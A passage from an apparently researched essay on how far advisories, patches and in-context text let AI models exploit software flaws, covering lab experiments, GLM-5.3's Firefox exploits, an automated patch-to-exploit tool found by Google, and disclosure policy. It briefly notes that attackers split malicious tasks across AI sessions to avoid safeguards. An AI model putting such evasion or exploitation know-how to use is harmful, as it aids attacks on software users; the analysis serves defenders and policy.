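Weak models had the information and still failed (top right cell), so it is not enough on its own. It is not always necessary either, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network for which no advisory could have existed (bottom left cell). The remaining possibility is that the information is enough for a model that is already skilled, and GPT-4 fits this well.

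A vulnerability description helps only a model that is capable enough to use it, and a highly capable model may not need it. The description enabled GPT-4 to exploit vulnerabilities, but the nine weaker models lacked the ability to make use of it.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie analyzed causes of this kind in 1965, using the example of a short circuit that starts a house fire. The short circuit isn't enough by itself, because something flammable must also be nearby, and it isn't necessary, because houses burn down for other reasons. But with everything else in place, the fire wouldn't have started without it. An investigator who calls the short circuit the cause is taking the flammable material for granted. Someone who says the advisory text was all that was missing is likewise taking GPT-4's training for granted.

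This is also why nobody can work out what share of the 2024 success came from the text. Without the description, GPT-4 loses 12 of its 13 successes, which would make the text responsible for 92% of them. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, all 13 disappear, which would make the model responsible for 100%. The two shares add up to 192% because 12 of the successes needed both the text and the model, so they are counted twice.

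Skill and information can partly replace each other. Opus 4.8 could crash Windows using 15 flaws but could not exploit any of them, though it could presumably have run finished exploits if given them. A patch was enough for Mythos Preview in eight cases. The more complete the text, the less skill it takes to use, so a very detailed set of instructions is nearly enough on its own.

Mythos Preview may have outperformed Opus 4.8 partly because its weights stored more facts about exploitation, and a good textbook in the context might close part of the gap for some models. But missing facts don't seem to explain the whole difference. Opus 4.8 had already assembled the parts of a Windows attack and failed to combine them, GPT-4's team of agents exploited about as many flaws without its reference documents as with them, and GLM-5.3 improved through practice. None of these cases is a direct test.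 A direct test would give a weaker model a thorough manual on exploitation and compare its results with those of a stronger model that has no manual.

### When added text should unlock an ability

If information works like a key, it should be possible to say in advance where it will open something. The software cases suggest five conditions:

- Somebody can write down the missing item.
- The model already has the component skills.
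- The model can quickly check whether an attempt has worked.
- Retries are cheap.
- The task involves no physical handling.

The first two matter most. For alf.io, GPT-4 lacked a web address, which is easy to write down, and it could already send a web request. On Windows, Opus 4.8 lacked the ability to combine several steps under tight constraints, and it is much less clear what written information would supply that.

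Quick checks and cheap retries turn a small chance of success into a large one. If each attempt works with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At GPT-4's average success rate of 40% per attempt, five attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success. The observed figure was 87%, because the agent failed every time on some flaws. Even a model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. But repeated attempts help only if the model can identify which one succeeded, since otherwise it has 50 candidates and no way to choose among them.

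The test environments made it easy for agents to check their work. In the Firefox test, the agent could run its input on both versions of the program and see the result at once. Researchers had also set up the Windows machine to crash immediately on a memory error, whereas an ordinary computer might have kept running with no visible sign of a problem. ExploitGym's kernel tasks gave agents much less feedback, and Mythos Preview exploited only 6% of those flaws, compared with 21% in ordinary programs. Wang and colleagues mention the poor feedback as one of several reasons for the lower rate. Kernel attacks can also depend on timing that the attacker doesn't fully control, so the difference can't be attributed to feedback alone.

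Failed attempts usually matter little while an attacker develops an exploit on a private copy of the software, but they matter much more on someone else's machine. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one attempt, which makes reliable exploits more valuable. An advisory could therefore be enough to build an exploit but not enough to use it successfully.

Physical handling is listed separately because when a task requires it, several of the other conditions tend to fail at once. Much of the know-how may be tacit, an agent with only a terminal can't carry out the steps, and a failed batch of dough wastes an afternoon rather than a few dollars in model fees. A robot or a willing human could do the physical work, but the tacit know-how, the slow checks and the time lost to failures might remain obstacles.

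The two most important conditions are nearly required. The others mostly affect how much effort success takes and how likely it is, since a sufficiently skilled model could succeed on its first attempt without feedback. This is still a hypothesis drawn from successes in software, where all five conditions usually hold together, and no study has removed them one at a time. A simple first experiment would be to give the same model the same 18 Firefox patches but delay every test result by an hour, or allow only one test per flaw.

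## New facts for a model whose training has ended

One line of text could give GPT-4 the web address it needed to attack alf.io, but it is hard to think of a line that would have taught Claude Opus 4.8 to combine the parts of its Windows attack. Some well-known doubts about present AI rest on this difference between supplying a fact and teaching a skill. The doubters think a model can take in new facts after training but can't get better at anything, so it stays about as capable, and as dangerous, as it was at release. The advisory experiments are supposed to be the counterexample to this view.

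### The argument from frozen weights

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A deployed model's weights do not change with use.
2. Text in the context gives a model new facts but not new skills.
3. An AI system that could do great harm on its own would have to learn new skills along the way.
4. So present systems can do only limited harm on their own, whatever they read.

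The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel similarly argued in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that a lack of continual learning keeps language models from doing ordinary office work. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to rewrite transcripts and pick out clips for the show. The models did these jobs passably but never improved the way a human editor does.

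Patel's main illustration is a saxophone lesson in which the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student tries to play from those notes. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, and Patel thinks users have no other way to teach a model. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) also argues that AI companies' spending on special training in web browsers and Excel would be pointless if their models could soon learn such things on the job.

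The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a reason to expect that supplying text in a model's context will not be enough. He imagines a model trained on data that never mentions linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then given several textbooks on it in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. To produce each word, a language model passes the context through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. The ideas in linear algebra also build on each other, since understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. With none of this in its weights, the model would have to work through these ideas from the beginning for every word it writes. A human student also starts out confused, but her brain changes as she studies, and after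 some weeks she can understand a sentence that meant nothing to her before.

This is the strongest version of the argument because it explains why learning new facts should differ from learning new skills. The model already has the ideas required to understand a new fact about a website, but lacks those required for a new field.

One general objection is that a model's output depends on its context as well as its weights, so keeping the weights constant does not keep the output constant. Similarly, an interpreter, the program that runs other programs, does something new with each program it receives, though it never changes. Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle compute anything this way, by following rules it doesn't understand, but thinks this is unrealistic in practice. Critics reply that a model can also write itself explanations that are easier to absorb than the textbook, then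 read them on the next step. Byrnes regards these notes as just more of the textbook. The dispute is about how much structure a text can convey to a model with fixed weights, which experiments can measure.

Neither Patel nor Byrnes quite concludes that because these models are limited, they are not very dangerous, though other people do. Byrnes concludes that frozen models with long contexts couldn't invent new fields of science. Patel's conclusion is about office work, and in the same essay he calls a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 plausible enough to prepare for.

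The premise that a model's weights stay fixed is the least controversial. Companies usually deploy a fixed set of weights (AI Engineer, 2026), and telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes. But the premise applies only to a particular release, so a limit based on it may not last long, as the jump in exploitation scores from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed.

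### Pointing, reminding and teaching

It is harder to determine whether text can give a model skills, partly because text can help in several ways that produce similar behavior.

A text *points* when it tells the model where to use an ability it already has, as the web address did for alf.io. It *reminds* when it brings up something the weights contain but the model would not have used. For example, a description that names cross-site request forgery can stop GPT-4 from trying only SQL injection on flusity-CMS. It *teaches* when it supplies something the weights lack, which lets the model do a kind of task it couldn't do before. Only teaching would be evidence against the premise that text gives facts but not skills.

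Two checks help determine whether a text taught the model a skill, gave it a pointer, or reminded it of something it already knew. If the text taught a skill, the model should be able to solve other problems of the same kind while the text is still in its context, whereas a pointer helps with only one problem. If the text was only a reminder, the model should be able to write something equally useful on its own, because the content was already in its weights.

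The official description of a CVE mostly shows a model where the flaw is, and the words that name the type of flaw prompt it to recall what it learned about that type in training. A model could learn from finished exploit instructions, but it might also just copy them.

### Flaws that the model could not have known

The cleanest test of new information is a June 2026 study from the University of Toronto, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues). The researchers used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics card, without retraining it. Three of their test machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff, but the model could read retrieved documents about these flaws during the task. An attempt counted as a success if it gained full administrative control.

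| Flaw | Successful attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marimo, a program for writing and running Python code | 13 of 27 | 48% |
| Dirty Frag, in Linux | 15 of 17 | 88% |
| Copy Fail, in Linux | 13 of 23 | 57% |
| All three | 41 of 67 | 61% |

Some of these documents contained much more than an advisory does. With a single document of publicly available exploit instructions, the model succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on the two Linux flaws. Rohlf suspected in 2024 that an agent was following an attack somebody else had worked out, and here that is openly the case. The study's main results also include no attempts on these flaws without the documents. The study shows that a knowledge cutoff doesn't protect software from an older model, but not that the model could have exploited the flaws from a two-sentence description. Xiao and colleagues' Windows flaws are better evidence on that point, because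 they also postdate the training of every model tested and those models worked from patches and advisories.

Guan and colleagues interpret their result by distinguishing *information*, which includes both what the weights hold and what the context adds, from the ability to *reason and decide*. They suspect that small models did badly in earlier security tests mainly because their weights hold fewer facts. A small model might correctly conclude that a website is open to SQL injection and still not know exactly how to word the attack. Putting the wording in the context supplies that missing detail. They think it can also prompt the model to recall related knowledge from training, after which it completes the rest of the attack by itself. The success rates can't separate these two effects.

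The failures fit this account less well. Malformed code caused 66% of the failed exploitation attempts across all the study's targets. In these attempts, the model had found the right flaw and chosen a suitable technique, but then made syntax mistakes, used a tool with the wrong settings, or did not carry the result of one step into the next. In another 25%, it knew the kind of flaw but looked in the wrong component.

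Guan and colleagues would count exact syntax as information, and sometimes it is. But losing track of a result between two steps looks more like a lack of skill than a missing fact, so more documentation probably wouldn't fix it. The documents gave this model most of what it needed, and what it still lacked was largely the procedural knowledge that Patel and Byrnes say text can't provide.

### Lessons from invented countries and products

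To test whether a model can learn from a text it is given, researchers need material that no model has seen in training. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write such material. Some invented a legal system for a fictional country or a new programming language, some altered real documents, and some used obscure or very recent material. The benchmark has 500 of these texts and 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so success depends on learning from them.

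With the text, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

The scoring makes the models look worse than they are, because a model must meet all of a task's yes-or-no criteria, and there are 16.6 of them on average. If the criteria were independent and a model met each with probability *q*, its score would be roughly *q*^16.6, so a score of 23.7% corresponds to a *q* of about 92%. The real share of criteria met is probably lower, since a model that misreads the text will fail several at once. Still, many of the failures may be near misses. In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan a drone delivery using the manual for an invented product. It rightly refused to call a function that doesn't exist, but it left out the airspace request that the manual requires and met only two of the four criteria.

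Scores depended heavily on what the text contained. Models did best when they could look up and apply explicit provisions. On legal and regulatory rules, all of them scored above 29%, and GPT-5.1 passed 40%. On new mathematical formalisms, most scored below 15%. They averaged about 12% when they had to work out a law from raw data or reason inside a simulated environment. New formalisms are the part of the benchmark most like Byrnes's textbook. The low scores there are consistent with Byrnes's view that the task is difficult, but if models simply couldn't do it, their scores would have been close to zero.

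Missing information explains very few of the errors. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the material given to the model, and found that only 0.4% could not be derived from it. Its twelve methods for helping models use the text brought limited gains over supplying the text alone. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 ignored relevant material in 55% of its failures and misapplied it in 62%; some failures involved both. Stronger models ignored material less often than weaker ones but misapplied it about as often.

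These models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better, but the direction of the result is less likely to change. Dou and colleagues describe the knowledge in their tasks as new and the reasoning that uses it as something the model already has. The advisory experiments suggest something similar about GPT-4.

### Written procedures

CL-bench mostly tests knowledge that people invented for it. Agent Skills are meant for practical work. They are folders of written instructions, often with scripts or reference files, that an agent can open when needed. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much Skills help agents on 87 tasks, most of which would take a specialist more than an hour. Each Skill had to cover a class of problems and could not contain the answer to the task, so it is a better test of teaching than an exploit document.

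Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, the average rose from 29.5% to 48.4%. Natural science gained the most, at 28.8 points. Software engineering and mathematics each gained about ten points, and Li and colleagues think models already know those fields well from training.

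The study also tested whether the experts' Skills only reminded the models of things they already knew. On three combinations, the agent first wrote its own Skills and then worked with only those. If reminders were enough, these Skills should have provided much of the same benefit. Instead, agents scored 8 to 12 points lower with their own Skills than with none, while the experts' Skills added 18 to 25 points. Part of the drop wasn't due to missing knowledge, because agents sometimes never opened their notes or used up effort writing them. But agents also confidently wrote some notes that were wrong, as one would expect if the models' weights didn't contain the information.

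So written procedures do seem to teach agents something, but it is unclear how much of it is skill. On the ten tasks with the largest gains, which averaged 67 points, the useful parts of the Skills included ready-made scripts, data sources, quirks of particular file types and the format the checker required. The scripts gave agents tools and the details about file types gave them facts, rather than skill. But much expert know-how may consist of such facts, and if so, the argument relies too heavily on the distinction between facts and skills.

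The reported gain is also probably an overestimate. When choosing tasks, Li and colleagues rejected those on which Skills made no measurable difference, which raises the average. They also didn't compare the Skills with irrelevant text of the same length. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) adds that nearly all such evidence comes from agents that were given the right Skill for the job, whereas an agent in ordinary use has to choose from the Skills its owner has installed.

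Exhaustive Skills helped less than those of standard length, adding 0.7 points compared with 21.5. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the agents did worse with Skills than without. In several of these, the Skill prescribed a more complicated method than the task needed, or replaced a better one that the agent would have used by default. OpenAI's o3 had a similar problem when it copied commands from hacking documents without adapting them to the website.

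### A language from a grammar book

*Machine Translation from One Book* (2024) tested the same question earlier by giving models a grammar of Kalamang, a newly documented language that was not in their training data. The models began to translate Kalamang, and they seemed to have learned it from the book.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, asked which part of the book had helped with translation. They separated its translated examples from its explanations and gave each to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below measure how closely a translation matches a reference, on a scale where 100 means the two are identical.

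| What the model read | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the language | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples, which make up less than a fifth of the book, accounted for nearly all of its benefit. Adding the explanations did not improve translation into English, but it raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, which Aycock and colleagues attributed to the extra vocabulary in the longer text. A few well-chosen examples for each word, under a thousand tokens in all, scored 38.9, higher than the whole book.

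The explanations do appear to double the score when the model has nothing else. But a simple program that translates word by word from a dictionary scores about 18 in both directions, so vocabulary could account for much of that gain too. Abstract rules were a little more useful when the task tested grammar directly. Adding a description of Kalamang's grammatical features to the examples raised the model's accuracy by up to three points when it had to tell a correct sentence from a scrambled one.

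Aycock and colleagues also trained a small translation model on the book's examples, which changes its weights, and compared it with Gemini reading the same examples in its context. The trained model scored higher when translating into Kalamang (34.2 against 26.6) and lower when translating into English (28.6 against 33.1). The models differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but if learning had to happen in the weights, we would expect the results to favor the trained model more clearly.

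This result comes from one 2024 model tested on 100 sentences, though tests on Nepali and Guarani gave similar results. If it also applies to advisories, a worked example may help an agent more than a careful account of the flaw. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving one group of agents a thorough explanation of a kind of attack and another group three old exploits of that kind.

### Python for a model from 1930

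A real experiment now roughly matches Byrnes's thought experiment. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a model called Talkie on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, which contain nothing about digital computers, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026). *Introducing talkie* describes how the researchers put example Python functions in the model's context and then gave it problems from a standard programming test, with 100 tries at each.

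Talkie solved some of the problems. In one, the context included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by repeating the line of code and changing a plus sign to a minus.

That goes beyond a strict reading of "facts but not skills", because the model wrote working code in a language that did not exist when its training data ended. But the step is quite small, and AI Beat (2026) describes the model's successes as "one-line programs or small modifications". People knew about ciphers and subtraction in 1930, so the examples taught Talkie a notation, though the idea of undoing a shift could have come from its weights. Learning from the linear algebra textbook would require dozens of new ideas that depend on one another, and no published test comes close to that.

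### Whether harm needs a new skill

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that each new software flaw is of a familiar kind. The path traversal flaw in cohttp was new in August 2026, but path traversal has been known for decades, as have missing permission checks like the one in Tutor LMS. An agent that exploits a thousand new CVEs uses the same skills each time and doesn't get better from one attack to the next.

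This is a fair description of the experiments. None of the advisory studies shows a model acquiring a kind of ability that its training left out, so the jump from 1 to 13 does not prove that text can replace learning.

But accepting the reply means giving up the premise that great harm requires new skills. If a familiar kind of flaw is enough to take control of a machine, an attacker doesn't need an unfamiliar one. A burglar who knows how to open only one kind of window can still rob every house that has it. The advisories are therefore evidence against a different part of the argument from the one people usually have in mind. The gap between facts and skills mostly remains, but it often doesn't matter for breaking into software.

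"Familiar" can also be defined so broadly that no result counts against the claim. A sceptic could describe Mythos Preview's unpublished technique for attacking V8, like most human inventions, as only a combination of old moves. The claim is testable only if somebody decides beforehand what counts as new, as the Kalamang and Talkie experiments did by controlling what the model had seen.

The complaint that agents don't accumulate knowledge from one session to the next is stronger. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares losing the context at the end of each session to amnesia. The usual remedy is to have the agent keep notes. Patel calls notes brittle and mentions a coding agent that undid a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. *When Memories Get Good* proposes training models to write and use better notes, but its author had not yet tried this.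 The results for self-written Skills in SkillsBench are discouraging, but the agents wrote those Skills before doing the work, so they had no experience to record.

Being unable to learn after training limits an agent less when it exploits software, for two reasons. Patel's complaint about brittle notes concerns domains outside software engineering. The essay treats software engineering separately because so much of it is already text. The attacker also doesn't have to accumulate all the knowledge itself. Researchers publish flaws, patches and exploits every day, and the next model trains on them. Meanwhile, any agent with a search tool can read what others have written about a recent attack, even if it has no memory of that attack. Published information helps much less with long operations inside an organisation, where an intruder has to learn how one particular place works and nobody has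 published a guide.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's essay, argued that something other than difficulty learning on the job holds AI back on most useful tasks. Greenblatt thinks models learn worse than people because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt. These weaknesses matter less in exploit development, where an agent can usually check quickly whether an exploit works and easily try again.

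## From a working exploit to attacks on real systems

In most experiments so far, researchers picked the flaw, set up the target and decided what counted as success. Attackers have to do all of that themselves before the target's owner installs the update. Evidence of how well they can do it comes from an experiment on current versions of Firefox and Chrome, and from organisations that track real break-ins.

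### Six versions of Firefox

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a security fix appears in the source code before it reaches users. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws. An attacker targeting the version people still run therefore has to work out which of the many changes fix security flaws.

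In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, an experiment for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could do this. They gave it one version of Firefox at a time, a few simple tools, and everything public on the day that version was released. They began by telling the model to look for fixes that the stable version did not yet contain. It then worked without help, choosing which flaws to use and how to combine them. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, had given their models each patch and used only Firefox's JavaScript engine.

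The goal was a web page that reads a file from a visitor's computer and sends it to the attacker, with no click or download. GLM-5.3 built one for each of the six versions current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise, and no company that ran the model for them, including its maker Zhipu AI, refused or blocked the work.

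The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A real attacker could use the live internet instead, but would probably have to pay for some trial and error. That is a one-time cost, and Firefox continually publishes new fixes that the attacker could then try to exploit.

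The attacks also needed more than public information. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 noticed an upcoming fix for a memory flaw and found a way to read and change memory inside the browser. It still couldn't reach the file, because Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a sealed-off process with little access to the rest of the computer. All the attacks on the most recent versions got past the sandbox with a separate flaw that nobody had published. A Russian Linux news site's *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) reports that the model found this flaw from scratch in each attack. Epoch told Mozilla about the flaw, which was fixed in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

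So the published fixes pointed the model to one flaw, and the model found the other on its own. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that public text is enough, although it strengthens the case that the model is dangerous. A model that can find one unpublished flaw might also have found a replacement for the published one, so only a run without the fixes could show how much they contributed.

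The six successes also count as fewer than six independent tests. Judging by the version numbers, three of the releases were minor updates to the other three, and the same unpublished flaw seems to have worked on all six. Ament and colleagues expect the October repair to make similar attacks harder. GLM-5.3 would presumably have to find another way out of the sandbox to break into version 159.0.

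The researchers also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Still, with the same kind of information and a similar total budget, GLM-5.3 got six results on Firefox and none on Chrome. Perhaps it found no equivalent in Chrome of the unpublished Firefox flaw, or perhaps it got stuck at an earlier step.

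### How attackers use AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers, reported in May 2026 that a criminal group had a zero-day exploit that GTIG believed AI had helped develop. The criminals had planned a mass attack, which GTIG thinks it may have prevented by discovering the flaw. As of early September, GTIG had still seen no fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets.

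That changed when Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November. GTIG had found a tool called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. The tool connects to several language models, some of which run locally. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, it continually compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, drafts an exploit when it finds a likely flaw, and runs the exploit automatically. This is close to what Brumley and colleagues built in 2008, except that nobody had to write a dedicated analysis program.

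The same server held data stolen from victims, many of them apparently French websites in media, entertainment and education. It also held scripts for guessing passwords and for keeping access to hacked sites, so the stolen data doesn't by itself prove that the system's patch-reading part worked well. The discovery does show that somebody has automated the whole sequence and aimed it at real websites.

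The attacks on users of PaperCut, whose software manages office printers, give a better idea of the speed. Attackers were already using two PaperCut flaws as zero-days in late August, so the first attacks did not depend on an advisory. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to build their own working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a new campaign began, hitting hundreds of organisations, and in one of them the intruders gained control of the whole network within minutes. The date and the number of victims were observed, but the use of AI is an inference, as Riley reports that the attackers are "believed to have relied on" language models.

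### Exploitation counts and exploitation times

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group [GTIG], 2026) gives statistics from January 2025 to August 2026. The monthly figures below come from *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) and from yearly totals in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). The N-day row is the difference between the two rows above it.

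| Average per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days among them | 8 | 11 |
| N-days among them | about 2.5 | about 7 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities that Google rates High Risk | about 2.3 | about 9.4 |

Exploited N-days more than doubled and accounted for somewhat over half of the total increase. Much of the rise in zero-days came from August, when there were 22.

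GTIG's explanation for the increase in N-days is much less certain than the count. In a passage quoted in *Google* (Greig, 2026), the researchers suggest only that attackers may now find it easier to use AI on patches, disclosure notices and proofs of concept than to look for new zero-days. The article's headline is less cautious, with the words "AI fuels exploitation". Another possible explanation is that attackers had more published flaws to choose from. The number of new CVEs per month doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, so attackers might have exploited more of them without any help from AI. In that case, AI would matter mainly because researchers use it to find flaws.

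GTIG's best-documented example has the same ambiguity. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven days, but these dates don't show how the attackers built their exploits.

The security firm Rapid7 tracked 43 high- and critical-severity flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an average of three days from disclosure to exploitation. A mean of three days is barely possible if the other 29% of cases took longer than a week, so the figure may be a median. It also excludes flaws that attackers haven't yet exploited, including recent ones they will exploit later, so it understates the typical delay.

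According to Zafran's *Google confirms AI built a zero day for mass exploitation*, the average time to exploit measured by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, fell from 63 days to less than zero in seven years. A commenter on Schneier's blog gives the latest average as minus seven days. A negative average means that attackers often exploit a flaw before it is public, when they can't have learned about it from an advisory. A larger share of these zero-days would lower the average even if attackers acted on advisories no faster than before, so the figure doesn't show how much AI speeds up the path from advisory to exploit.

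Rapid7 also looked for AI directly and found that it played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it followed. Christiaan Beek, who heads its intelligence work, accepts that AI has caused an explosion in the discovery of flaws but told Pogorelec that an explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized". GTIG's counts support Beek to some extent, because attackers are known to have exploited only 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026. But the 8% is probably an underestimate, because investigators usually see only the attack, and an exploit written by a model can look just like one written by a person. GTIG learned how exploit_agent worked because its operator was careless with a server.

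### What an advisory leaves the attacker to do

Exploitation may be rare partly because an attack takes more than an exploit. Xiao and colleagues write that attackers also need time and resources to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. A break-in also has to be worth something to the attacker.

| What a campaign needs | What an advisory supplies | What the attacker still has to find |
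|---|---|---|
| Targets | The product and the affected versions | Who runs that version and is worth attacking |
| An exploit | The kind of flaw and roughly where it is | The method, unless a patch or proof of concept reveals it |
| Delivery | Often, whether an attack needs a login or an action by the user | A way to reach the machine or the person |
| Avoiding detection | Nothing | Knowledge of how the victim watches its systems |
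| A gain from the break-in | At most, what the flaw gives access to | Knowledge of the victim's network and data |

How much of this matters depends on the flaw. In Rapid7's sample, 34 of the 43 flaws could be exploited without a login or any action by a user. If a server with such a flaw is open to the internet, an attacker needs little more than a connection to deliver the exploit. Advisories probably help attackers most with flaws of this kind, including the Tutor LMS flaw, which also required no login. The Firefox attacks could target almost any of the browser's 200 million users, but the attacker has to get people to visit the malicious page.

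Advisories make it harder for attackers to avoid detection, because security companies use them to write rules that recognise or block the attack. AI agents are also not yet good at staying hidden. Intruders used CAIRN, an open-source framework of AI agents, in an attack on the US aerospace sector, and another such framework, PentAGI, was used to scan organisations in Asia for flaws. According to Riley, frameworks like these leave a conspicuous trail when they run without restrictions, which makes them easier to detect for now.

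People also still do some of the work. In the cases Rapid7 documented, people chose the targets and objectives, while AI helped make tactical decisions and carried them out. Some attackers split a malicious task across several AI sessions so that no single session would trigger the model's safeguards.

Xiao and colleagues argue that a shortage of experts used to hold back exploit development more than any other step. If so, making exploits easier to develop should increase the number of attacks until something else runs short, such as people to choose victims and use the access gained. The low share of flaws that are exploited is consistent with this argument, but it's weak evidence because attackers have never needed most of the catalogued flaws and can use one good flaw in a widely used product for hundreds of break-ins.

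### The same text for both sides

A company that runs a few hundred products can't urgently install updates for all the roughly 10,000 flaws that become public each month. To find the few that matter, its staff need to know whether an attack requires a login, which settings expose the flaw and what an attack looks like. Nobody can restrict a public advisory to honest readers, so an attacker's AI agent can use the same details to narrow its search.

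One response is to publish less about each flaw. This should hinder weaker models, like the GPT-4 of 2024, that can exploit a flaw but struggle to find it. But Mozilla was already publishing almost nothing about its fixes before release, and GLM-5.3 still picked out the security fixes from the code. Where attackers can read the patch, a vaguer advisory mostly hurts defenders, who have less time to study each flaw than an attacker who needs only one. Withholding detail makes more sense for services that run entirely on the vendor's machines, because outsiders never receive a patch to compare with the old code and users have nothing to install.

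Developers could instead hide the fix itself until it ships. Ament and colleagues recommend this, and it would have denied GLM-5.3 the information it started from. Madhavapeddy, the OCaml maintainer, has proposed private development as one of several changes, according to the same commenter on Schneier's blog. This would hurt open-source projects, which rely on outsiders to review and test changes in public. With fewer reviewers, more fixes may be faulty. The fix also stops being secret once it is released, even for closed software, since Mythos Preview built exploits from the machine code of Windows updates.

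Ament and colleagues also suggest that developers avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. This would stop an agent from building a whole attack from one batch of patches, but it would leave a known flaw open for longer. Staggering the fixes would not have prevented the recent Firefox attacks, in which one of the flaws was unpublished.

Faster releases don't depend on keeping anything secret. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed two days at most, which leaves several days of exposure even on a weekly schedule. Faster releases also help only if people install them. Browsers largely update themselves, but organisations often take weeks to patch their other software. Quick releases also leave less time for testing, and an update that breaks things gives users a reason to postpone the next one.

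The most concrete change so far is a shorter embargo. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, used to give vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and another 30 for the fix to reach users. In November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it now publishes the details 90 days after telling the vendor, whether or not there is a fix. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the limit is seven days. Project Zero can make exceptions where delay would prevent widespread harm, and it has done so five times in 12 years.

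Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives Project Zero's reasons. AI makes it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw during the embargo. It also shortens the time from patch to exploit so much that a delay of zero is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", so withholding details for a month after the patch gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate over each one. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, adds that a vendor's severity rating won't change the disclosure date, because severity affects the harm to users but not the chance that attackers find the flaw.

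The case against is that a vendor may miss the deadline, and then everyone can read about a flaw that has no fix. A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose attackers have a 0.5% chance per day (an invented figure) of finding the flaw by themselves. The chance that they find it within *T* days is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ᵀ,

which is 36% for 90 days and 14% for 30. If every vendor would meet either deadline, the shorter one is clearly better. If some vendors would meet the longer deadline but miss the shorter one, and publication without a fix always leads to an attack, the shorter deadline is better only if fewer than about a quarter of them miss it. A higher daily chance of discovery generally favors the shorter deadline, unless it is so high that attackers find nearly everything within 30 days anyway. The calculation ignores the time users take to install the fix, and any attack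 that starts from the patch before the details come out.

A 30-day disclosure deadline can be tight even for a fairly prompt vendor, as the later flaw in the paid version of Tutor LMS shows. Wordfence told Themeum about the flaw on 14 January 2026, and Themeum released a patch 16 days later. Under a 30-day deadline, the details would have become public on 13 February, one day before sites on Wordfence's free plan got the firewall rule that blocked attacks.

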